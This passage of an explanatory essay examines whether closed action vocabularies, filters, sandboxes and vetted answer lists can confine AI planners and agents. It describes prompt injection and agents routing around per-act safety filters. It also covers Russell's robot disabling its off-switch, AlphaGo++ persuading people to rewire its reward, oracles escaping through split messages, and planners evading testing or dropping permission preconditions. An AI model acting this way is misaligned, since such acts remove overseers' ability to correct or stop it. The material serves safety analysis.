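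*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) mentions that constrained decoding can distort the model's probabilities, because the filter works one token at a time and cannot undo an earlier choice. Suppose the model begins with "refund" with probability 0.6 and "message" with probability 0.4. All its messages are valid, but 90 percent of its refunds would name an order that does not exist. Without a filter, valid refunds have a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so they make up 0.06 / 0.46, or 13 percent, of the model's valid calls. With the filter, refunds make up 60 percent of its calls, because the model still begins with "refund" just as often and then has to name a real order.

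Some filters remove acts the designer wanted to keep. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a filter that forces a model to answer in a fixed data format can also block the markers that open a tool call, so the model cannot use any of its tools.

### One parameter that accepts any text

Now the shop adds a second tool, which sends a message of 200 characters to the customer or to a member of staff. Even if the message can contain only the 26 letters and the space, the number of possible messages is

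$$27^{200} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{286}.$$

The vocabulary still meets the definition of closed, since it is finite and the model cannot add to it. A grammar can enforce the 200-character limit. But the list is too long for anyone to read, and a reviewer can no longer tell from the schema what the agent can bring about. For example, if the agent can write to the accounts department, it could get around the shop's limit of 20 refunds by asking for another.

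*Decode-Time Grammars* measures in bits how much freedom a filter leaves. If a finished output took $T$ steps and the filter allowed $n_t$ tokens at step $t$, the measure is

$$\log_2 n_1 + \log_2 n_2 + \dots + \log_2 n_T.$$

A fixed string scores zero. A refund scores $\log_2 5 + \log_2 4 \approx 4.3$ bits, slightly more than a hint in Hanabi. If each character is one token, the message scores $200 \log_2 27 \approx 951$ bits.

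The number of possible values is only part of the problem. Suppose the shop lets the agent choose a refund from 0 to 500 dollars in one-cent steps. That parameter has 50,001 values, but one rule covers them all, for example that no refund may exceed the price of the order. Free text has no such rule, because a message's effect depends on who reads it and what they do next. A PDDL file might give the message tool a single effect, that a message has been sent, whatever its text.

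A tool that runs code is the limiting case, because its schema rules out almost nothing. The schema has one parameter, the script, and a script can do whatever the computer permits. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss an assistant that sorts a user's files and has full access to the command line. It could in principle do every job they consider, but it could also delete many files by mistake. They recommend running such code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with only the connections it needs. What the model can do then depends mainly on the sandbox's permissions.

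### Designs that keep the list short

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues were looking for protection against prompt injection, in which a text that the model reads, such as an email, contains instructions and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The strictest of their designs is the action-selector pattern. The model reads the user's request and picks one of several acts that the developers have written in advance, much as a switchboard operator connects a call. A customer-service agent might have three acts:

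- send the customer a link to their last order,
- direct them to the page for changing their password, or
- direct them to the page for changing their payment details.

The model never sees the result of an act, so nothing in the result can influence it. An act can also be a template, such as a database query with a blank for the model to fill. The protection then depends on what the model is allowed to put in the blank.

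The design makes an assistant considerably less useful. In the assistant that sorts files, it moves most of the work to whoever writes the commands and loses most of the model's ability to handle vague requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each request with a list of expected ones and runs the one that matches. It would turn away customers with reasonable questions that the developers had not foreseen. They list the design as an option for two of the ten applications they study.

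Other designs fix part of the vocabulary and leave the rest open. In one, the model writes its whole sequence of calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it could still change the text of the email. Another design avoids free text by limiting the model's answers. To find this month's invoices, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no, so at worst a misleading file is wrongly listed as an invoice.

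None of these designs gives the acts preconditions. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) adds them. A human expert wrote a PDDL domain file for each of three sets of acts, two for simulated homes and one for a real four-legged robot with an arm. The language model first translates a request into a PDDL goal, and a classical planner tries to reach it. If the planner fails, the language model proposes a single act from the list. The planner then checks the act's preconditions, and if they do not hold, it looks for a plan that makes them hold and runs that plan first.

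The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed. The last row is for the real robot.

| Tasks | Language model | Model alone | With precondition check | With check and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 household tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| 134 household tasks | GPT-4o | 61.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| 16 harder household tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| 16 harder household tasks | GPT-4o | 31.2 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
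| 10 tasks for the real robot | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |

On the real robot, the classical planner without a language model completed three of the ten tasks. The sample is small, with one run per task for each version, and the models are now old. In the simulated homes, between 23 and 37 percent of the acts that the language model proposed were invalid when the check was its only help.

For the harder household tasks in these experiments, Byrd and colleagues deliberately removed the acts for heating, cooling and cleaning from the list, then asked the agent to cook an egg and rinse a pan. The classical planner almost never found a complete plan for these tasks. The full system could also use the language model's knowledge of what stoves and taps are for, and with GPT-4o it completed 15 of the 16. So leaving "cook" off the list doesn't stop the agent from cooking an egg with the acts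 that remain.

The real robot's eight acts include speaking to a person. In one task it had to put a bag next to a traffic cone, but the bag was not in view. A bystander who knew about the bag offered to provide it in return for something to drink. The robot completed the task with help from this person, whose acts were not on its list.

Agents can get around a filter that checks one act at a time. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools. Software blocked 94 percent of the unsafe acts, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for others to repeat it.

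### What a fixed list costs

Developers give agents a code tool largely because closed lists have drawbacks. The case for code as an action format goes back to CodeAct, a 2024 system in which the model acts by writing Python. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20 percent and needed 30 percent fewer turns than other formats.

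Patel and colleagues tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 requests from a standard benchmark. Each model answered once with ordinary tool calls and once with a script that called the same tools. Scripts did at least as well as tool calls for 11 of the models, but their average over all 14 was slightly lower, at 77.0 percent against 78.6. This was because three older OpenAI models wrote the escape sequence for a line break where a real line break belonged, which crashed their scripts and lowered their scores by 20 to 27 points. The other 11 models averaged 78.0 percent with tool calls and 82.3 percent with scripts.

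Scripts helped most when a request needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required tool call without a script when a request needed up to 70, but it needed a script to make all 100. The tools only returned their own arguments, so the test measured how well models write calls, not how well they use the answers.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open models on 119 office tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, and a program checked the state of the company afterwards. Rai published the analysis plan before the main runs. In one version, the model saw the schemas of all the tools. In another, a small separate model first picked the few tools that seemed relevant. In the third, the model searched for tools and wrote scripts that called them.

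| Model | All tools: success (%) | Preselected tools: success (%) | Code: success (%) | All tools: tokens per task | Preselected tools: tokens per task | Code: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 82.4 | 99.2 | 26,602 | 15,099 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 16,779 | 10,439 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 74,608 | 35,547 | 7,553 |

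Code saved 70 to 90 percent of the tokens. It clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's gain could be chance. For Nemotron, preselection did as well as code, and it keeps the vocabulary closed because it only shortens the list. Code also needed good documentation. When Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, Gemma's success with code fell to 66.4 percent and Nemotron's to 16.0, well below their success with ordinary calls.

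*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same robot movements as tools and as Python functions. Across 700 simulated tasks, the success rate was 63.1 percent with tools and 71.7 percent with code. On the tasks that both versions solved, code reduced the average number of calls to the language model from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost per task from $1.63 to $0.74. In one task, both versions dropped a coffee pot. The code version worked out the tilt of the lid from camera data, set the pot upright and placed it on the burner. The code version could also choose which camera images to look at, while the tool version received three after every move, so code itself accounts for only part of the savings.

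A structured list can also be cheaper. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave programming agents a set of acts for reading and editing code, based on the structure of the program. This reduced the total cost by 19.5 percent for GPT-5, 32.6 percent for GPT-5-mini and 17.4 percent for Qwen3-32B, and all three solved more tasks. The vocabulary is hardly closed, though, because the editing act must still accept new code.

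In these studies, code's advantage comes mostly from loops, from passing one tool's result to the next without sending it through the model, and from keeping intermediate results out of the prompt. These gains don't require unrestricted scripts. If scripts can affect the outside world only by calling listed tools, each one expands into a sequence of listed calls, as the macros that Fikes and colleagues added to STRIPS in 1972 expanded into the original operators. The guarantee then depends on the program that runs the scripts enforcing that limit. Patel and colleagues ran their scripts in an ordinary command line, and Rai's sandbox limited the resources a script could use but did not isolate it from the rest of the machine. Neither experiment measured how much of the advantage remains when scripts can act only through listed tools.

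### Tools that arrive during the run

In Rai's code version, the model finds its tools by searching a catalogue. The main test used the company's 42 tools, and other runs added as many as 1,958 more from a public catalogue. As with Ji's loadable modules, a fixed catalogue keeps the vocabulary closed, but in the largest run a reviewer would have 2,000 entries to read. Li and colleagues note that each request to a tool-calling service may come with a different set of tools and its own access rules, so the reviewer also needs to know which set applies to which user.

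Hua and colleagues built a filter for lists of tools that change. Their grammar can grow while the model is in the middle of an output, for example because the agent has just discovered a new tool's schema. The program then updates only the earlier conclusions that the new rules could affect, instead of rereading the whole text. This is 10.7 to 11.5 times faster than the best method that starts over. Hua and colleagues prove that the result is the same.

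This filter is as exact as one with a fixed grammar, but the vocabulary is open if the agent's own search can add schemas. The proof that every finished call lies in $L(G)$ still holds, but $G$ is then the final grammar rather than the one somebody reviewed.

Agents can also write their own tools. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the model could define helper functions, such as a careful descent that checks for contact, and reuse them within a task, but they were deleted before the next one. Si and colleagues also mention systems that keep what they write, including Voyager, an agent that built a library of its own programs in the game Minecraft, and ASPIRE, which turns a robot's experience into reusable skills. A saved skill that only combines listed movements is a macro and adds no new kind of act. A saved skill that can also open files or use the network may do things that no listed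 movement does, and it will be available in later tasks under whatever name the agent gave it.

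## Whether a general planner can be confined by its vocabulary

Even if reliable software enforces the list of acts and the planner cannot edit it, the list may fail to confine a planner that knows more about the world than the list's author did. The standard test case is the off-switch, because people who can always switch a machine off can limit the damage from its other faults.

### What it takes to defend an off-switch

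Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would have foreseen the attempt and acted to prevent it. The machine would only have to pursue its objective and predict that it will fail if somebody switches it off, so it would not need a wish to stay alive. On a lecture slide, Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and must disable its off-switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

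A planner can reason like this only if its model includes its own running as a precondition of its acts, somebody who might switch it off, and an act that stops them. Suppose the storage robot's author adds only the first, a fact called running that every act requires. The plans stay the same, because under the frame assumption running remains true unless one of the robot's own acts makes it false. None does, so the planner has no shutdown to prevent.

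A chess program models an opponent, but that opponent can only make chess moves. A programmer could add a rule that Black may switch off the program, and so win, whenever a black rook stands on a1. When playing White, the program would then guard a1 much as it guards its king, using the same moves and search as before.

Real chess programs are the best argument for confining a planner by its vocabulary and model, because their rules don't include the machine's off-switch. Such a program receives the same position and rules whether or not the machine has an off-switch, so it plays the same move. A faster computer only lets it look further ahead in the same tree of chess moves, so superhuman strength does not help it get around a safeguard that its model leaves out.

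AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had a similarly narrow model of its opponent. According to Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, it picked moves more or less at random once it found that the opponent could force a win. A person would try the trickiest move and hope for a mistake, but AlphaGo's search assumed that the opponent would play perfectly, so it made no allowance for mistakes.

The argument assumes that the program's model leaves out the switch. This is easy to check if the program reads its rules from a file, but hard if it learns its model, as MuZero does, because what the model leaves out then has to be tested empirically.

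### Safeguards that the planner does not represent

A planner that does not represent a safeguard will not protect it either. Suppose the robot's off-switch is on the wall of r2. A planner with no fact about the switch may stack boxes in front of it, just as the original planner darkens the camera on every delivery to r3.

But testing finds accidents more easily than deliberate evasion. Suppose ordinary deliveries block the switch once in 1,000 runs. A tester who watches 3,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, and can then move the switch. A planner that represents the switch and does better when nobody can press it could look for a way to block it that never occurs in ordinary deliveries, so those 3,000 runs would be weak evidence about the next run.

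The author can also put the switch where no listed act can affect it, such as outside the building. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how often ordinary plans run into the safeguard. This practically never happens with a chess computer's power cable, but it happens with the robot's camera on every trip to r3.

### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that in most real settings nobody can work out everything a planner could do by combining permitted acts. In *Rich domain*, his page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, he calls a domain rich relative to our intelligence to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to search all the best strategies, and its known mechanics don't let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen.

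The rules of tic-tac-toe meet neither condition, since they allow at most 9! = 362,880 games. The rules of chess allow far too many games to search, but some limits on what can happen are easy to prove. For example, no sequence of legal moves gives White ten queens, because White starts with one queen and eight pawns. The storage robot's model is similar, since the one-line proof that o1 stays on under the restricted switch-off schema works for any number of boxes.

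Yudkowsky considers real-world tic-tac-toe a richer domain than the abstract game of Go, because a real machine playing a real person also affects that person, the room and its own circuits. His example of such physical interaction is an evolved circuit that worked as a radio. He also recommends the worst-case assumption that a more intelligent system will find the tiniest loophole in our reasoning. Anyone who relies on a domain being narrow should therefore flag the assumption that it is narrow each time.

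The usual reply is that an author needs only to prove a limit on what the plans can do, not examine each plan. Such a proof holds inside the model, but in the real building a blown fuse could still cut the power to o1. If the planner works only from its two files, that would be an accident, because the planner cannot choose a plan in order to overload a circuit, as it could if it knew about fuses from elsewhere. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against a planner with broad knowledge than against a classical one.

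### Closed acts and open knowledge

Russell imagines AlphaGo++, a far more capable version of AlphaGo that is designed to maximise its reward signal. It can still only place stones. By experimenting, it learns that the universe contains more than the Go board, works out how its computer and code operate, and concludes that other entities must exist. It tries out patterns of stones to see whether these entities can interpret them. Eventually it uses the patterns to persuade the entities to reprogram its reward signal so that it always gets +1. Researchers call this kind of takeover wireheading.

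Every move in this story is a legal Go move, so a mask or a plan validator would pass all of them. The vocabulary stays closed throughout, but the machine's model changes, which changes its reasons for picking moves.

The story is a thought experiment that rests on several empirical premises. The machine must get enough evidence about the world outside the board, which a program that sees only positions and results may never do. It must be able to learn from that evidence, and people must read the patterns and act on them. Russell says that reinforcement learning works as intended when the reward comes from outside the machine's universe, through a process the machine can never modify. The dispute is over whether a closed list of moves is enough to keep that process outside.

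A language model does not need most of the steps in that story, because its training text already describes computers, operators and off-switches. The first premise is true of it. In the DESPITE tests, the best models avoided most of the dangers that their domain files left out, so they use knowledge from outside those files when planning, even when no listed action refers to it.

A theorem gives a more general reason to expect a broadly capable agent to have broad knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that pursue many different goals in an environment they can fully observe, where the next state depends only on the present state and the act. An agent that performs within a fixed margin of the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment. The proof shows how to recover this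 model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

These results do not show that every capable agent represents its off-switch. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to capture only the properties of the environment that matter for its purpose. An agent that sorts boxes well could know nothing about a switch in the basement that nobody ever presses. But a switch that people use in the middle of tasks affects whether those tasks succeed, so a general agent has especially strong reason to learn about it. The proofs may also help testers. If testers can recover an agent's model from its choices, they could in principle check whether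 the model includes the switch, though they would have to pose goals that depend on it.

Russell wants to solve the problem by changing the machine's aim rather than shortening its list of moves. The machine would treat the reward signal as information about the real reward, not as the reward itself, so it would only lose information by taking over the signal. In slides from a talk, Russell (2017) takes a related approach to the off-switch and cites a theorem that a robot has an interest in letting people use it. In his account, the robot is uncertain about what people want and learns something from their decision to switch it off.

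### Answers from a vetted list

A planner's output can be limited even if its knowledge cannot. In the strictest version, the machine only answers questions and has to choose each answer from a short list. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a low-bandwidth oracle. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the machine is arbitrarily intelligent, its reward is highest if it escapes, and at least one possible output, $e$, would lead to its release. With a free choice of outputs, it would choose $e$.

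The designers therefore give the oracle a list $L$ of allowed answers, and check beforehand that none of them could lead to its release. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The guarantee has the same form as the closure property. Every answer the oracle gives is in $L$ and $e$ is not, so the oracle never gives $e$. The argument assumes nothing about the oracle's knowledge or goals, so it answers the objection about open knowledge, provided people can vet every output.

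This is plausible for a list of two answers. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length $K$ of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This empirical estimate is shaky because nobody can measure how short a dangerous message from a much more intelligent writer could be.

A low-bandwidth oracle can still answer useful questions. For example, $L$ could contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question could be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is

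$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where $r(o)$ is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. With 20 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 17/19 or about 0.89 for the third best, and 0 for the worst.

The oracle's answer may still affect the outcome. Shares it picks may rise because investors hear of its choice. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those in which the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The best answer should be the same whether or not the oracle answers.

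An experiment on fictional companies illustrates the effect. If people see the prediction, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to predict 10.5, which would raise the profit.

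The oracle in the experiment avoids this because Armstrong and O'Rourke train it differently. They occasionally hide its answer from everyone, and an automatic system compares the answer with what happens. The oracle receives a reward only in these cases, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answers, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which people read every answer, but the oracle plans with a model in which nobody does. The designers deliberately leave the reading of answers out of the model, just as a chess program's model happens to leave out its off-switch. This confines the planner only as long as it keeps planning with the model its designers gave it.

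### How repeated choices add up

Each call to the shop's refund tool is a choice among 20 options, so it carries about 4.3 bits. Ten calls allow $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, sequences, so they carry about 43 bits. About 220 refunds could carry as much information as a 200-character message, and a busy shop might make that many in a day.

Reviewing each act separately therefore does not cover everything the planner can express over time. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about two oracles. Suppose that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, which allows 32 answers, and that a question has 1,024 possible answers. One oracle could give the first 5 bits and another the last 5, which covers all 32 × 32 = 1,024 answers. Even if every 5-bit answer is safe on its own, a pair may not be, because each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

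The proposed remedy is to reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so that neither gains from a joint message. This requires that people can verify the first half of the answer. A single oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. If its reward depends on the state of the world after many questions, it may give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A limited vocabulary does not ensure that a trained system ignores everything after its next answer, so confinement also depends on that empirical premise.

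A Go board has 361 points, so AlphaGo++'s first move can carry up to 8.5 bits. If it ignored the game and placed 100 stones freely, it could send about 800 bits, enough for roughly 170 letters and spaces. This is far more than Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5 bits, which helps explain why a closed list of legal moves did not reassure Russell.

Bits measure how many different things a planner can express, not how much harm each one could do. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but its effect depends on the question, which could be whether to demolish a building. An operator who wants to limit a planner's influence therefore has to count its choices and also check the worst result of each.

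### Listing permitted changes

A designer can also list the permitted changes to the world instead of the permitted acts. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed this in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). His agent divides the world into objects and assigns each object a probability of belonging to each class. When probability moves from one class to another, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved, unless the change is on the list. Suppose a knock lowers the probability that an object is a vase from 0.95 to 0.05 and raises the probability that it is a heap of shards by 0.90. If "vase to shards" is not on the list, the penalty is proportional to 0.90. Each listed change has a direction, so a designer can permit repairs without permitting breakages.

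The method keeps the main advantage of omission, that the author does not have to think of each harm beforehand, and it also covers side effects of permitted acts. Turner tested it in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the list finished every world without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

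For the storage robot, a list that permits only changes in the positions of the robot and the boxes would penalise switching off o1, even if the list's author had never thought about the camera. But as with any penalty, a large enough reward for the delivery would outweigh it.

The method also depends on how the agent divides up the world. Turner notes that it would not penalize passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive remains a drive. If "floor to broken floor" is not on the list, an agent that comes to see the floor as many separate tiles may still remove them without penalty. An agent that revises its concepts can therefore escape the limits of a list written in the old ones, much as a planner kept ignorant of the off-switch is no longer confined once it learns about it.

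Turner and his critics regard another fault as more serious. The agent is penalised for unlisted changes no matter who causes them, so it has a reason to stop other people from making them. It might, for example, keep an electrician from taking the camera apart. Turner calls this "clinginess". In the discussion below *Worrying about the Vase*, one reader suggested penalising only the changes that would not have happened without the agent. Turner replied that this would still penalise people's reactions to what the agent does. Another commenter expected the approach to help with housecleaning robots but to stop helping at some point before superintelligence. Turner also doubted that it would scale.

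In a related method, the list covers features of the state, and the agent asks a person before changing a few other features. This method is closer to a closed vocabulary because a person, rather than the agent, decides when the list grows.

### Problems that need a new act

A closed list also stops a planner from solving problems that the list's author did not foresee. Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) call these MacGyver problems in *The MacGyver Test*. In one example, an agent has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver. A coin would work, but the agent's model lists only a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer as tools, so no plan exists until the agent starts to treat the coin as a tool.

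Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *MacGyver Problems*, define them through reachable states. Let $R_W$ be the states that the agent could reach with all its physical abilities, and $R_\Sigma$ those it can reach with the acts and facts in its present model. A goal poses a MacGyver problem if the states that satisfy it lie in

$$R_W \setminus R_\Sigma.$$

If a planner has no action schema for smashing, it cannot reach any state in which the robot has smashed the camera. Such omissions rule out solutions its designer did not foresee as well as forbidden results, and an agent that can extend its own model can reach both.

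Their example solution shows how this could happen. A robot arm has to move a block across a table without touching the block, and a cup stands nearby. The robot first breaks its single pick-and-place act into smaller movements. It then drops the requirement that it hold an object before moving it sideways, and discovers that it can nudge things. Next it turns the cup over onto the block, notices that the block has disappeared, and invents a fact for "enclosed". Finally it learns to push the cup along with the block inside.

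Dropping a precondition is a sensible experiment with a cup and a block. But the lunar rover's need for permission from Earth is also a precondition, and a rover that solved problems this way might try dropping that requirement too.

Sarathy and Scheutz presented their solution as an illustration and wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet achieved a general one. They also showed that recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Language models can avoid some of this difficulty by using general knowledge, though not always well. In *MacGyver* (2023), human judges rated GPT-4's solutions to such problems efficient 18.9 percent of the time and infeasible 37.5 percent of the time. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Byrd and colleagues' agent, built on a later model, cooked an egg without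 an act for cooking. The experiments with code tools measured what agents lose when they are restricted to a fixed list of acts.

How much a planner loses by having a closed vocabulary depends on its job. A shop's refund agent that meets an unforeseen request can pass it to an employee, who can ask the developers for a new tool. The planner still cannot add actions itself, and its vocabulary grows only as fast as people review the additions. *Creative Problem Solving in Intelligent Agents*, a survey from 2022, argues that improvisation matters most for robots in space, under water, in remote places and at disaster sites, where they are very likely to meet circumstances that nobody planned for. In many of these places it is also hardest to reach a person who could approve a new action.
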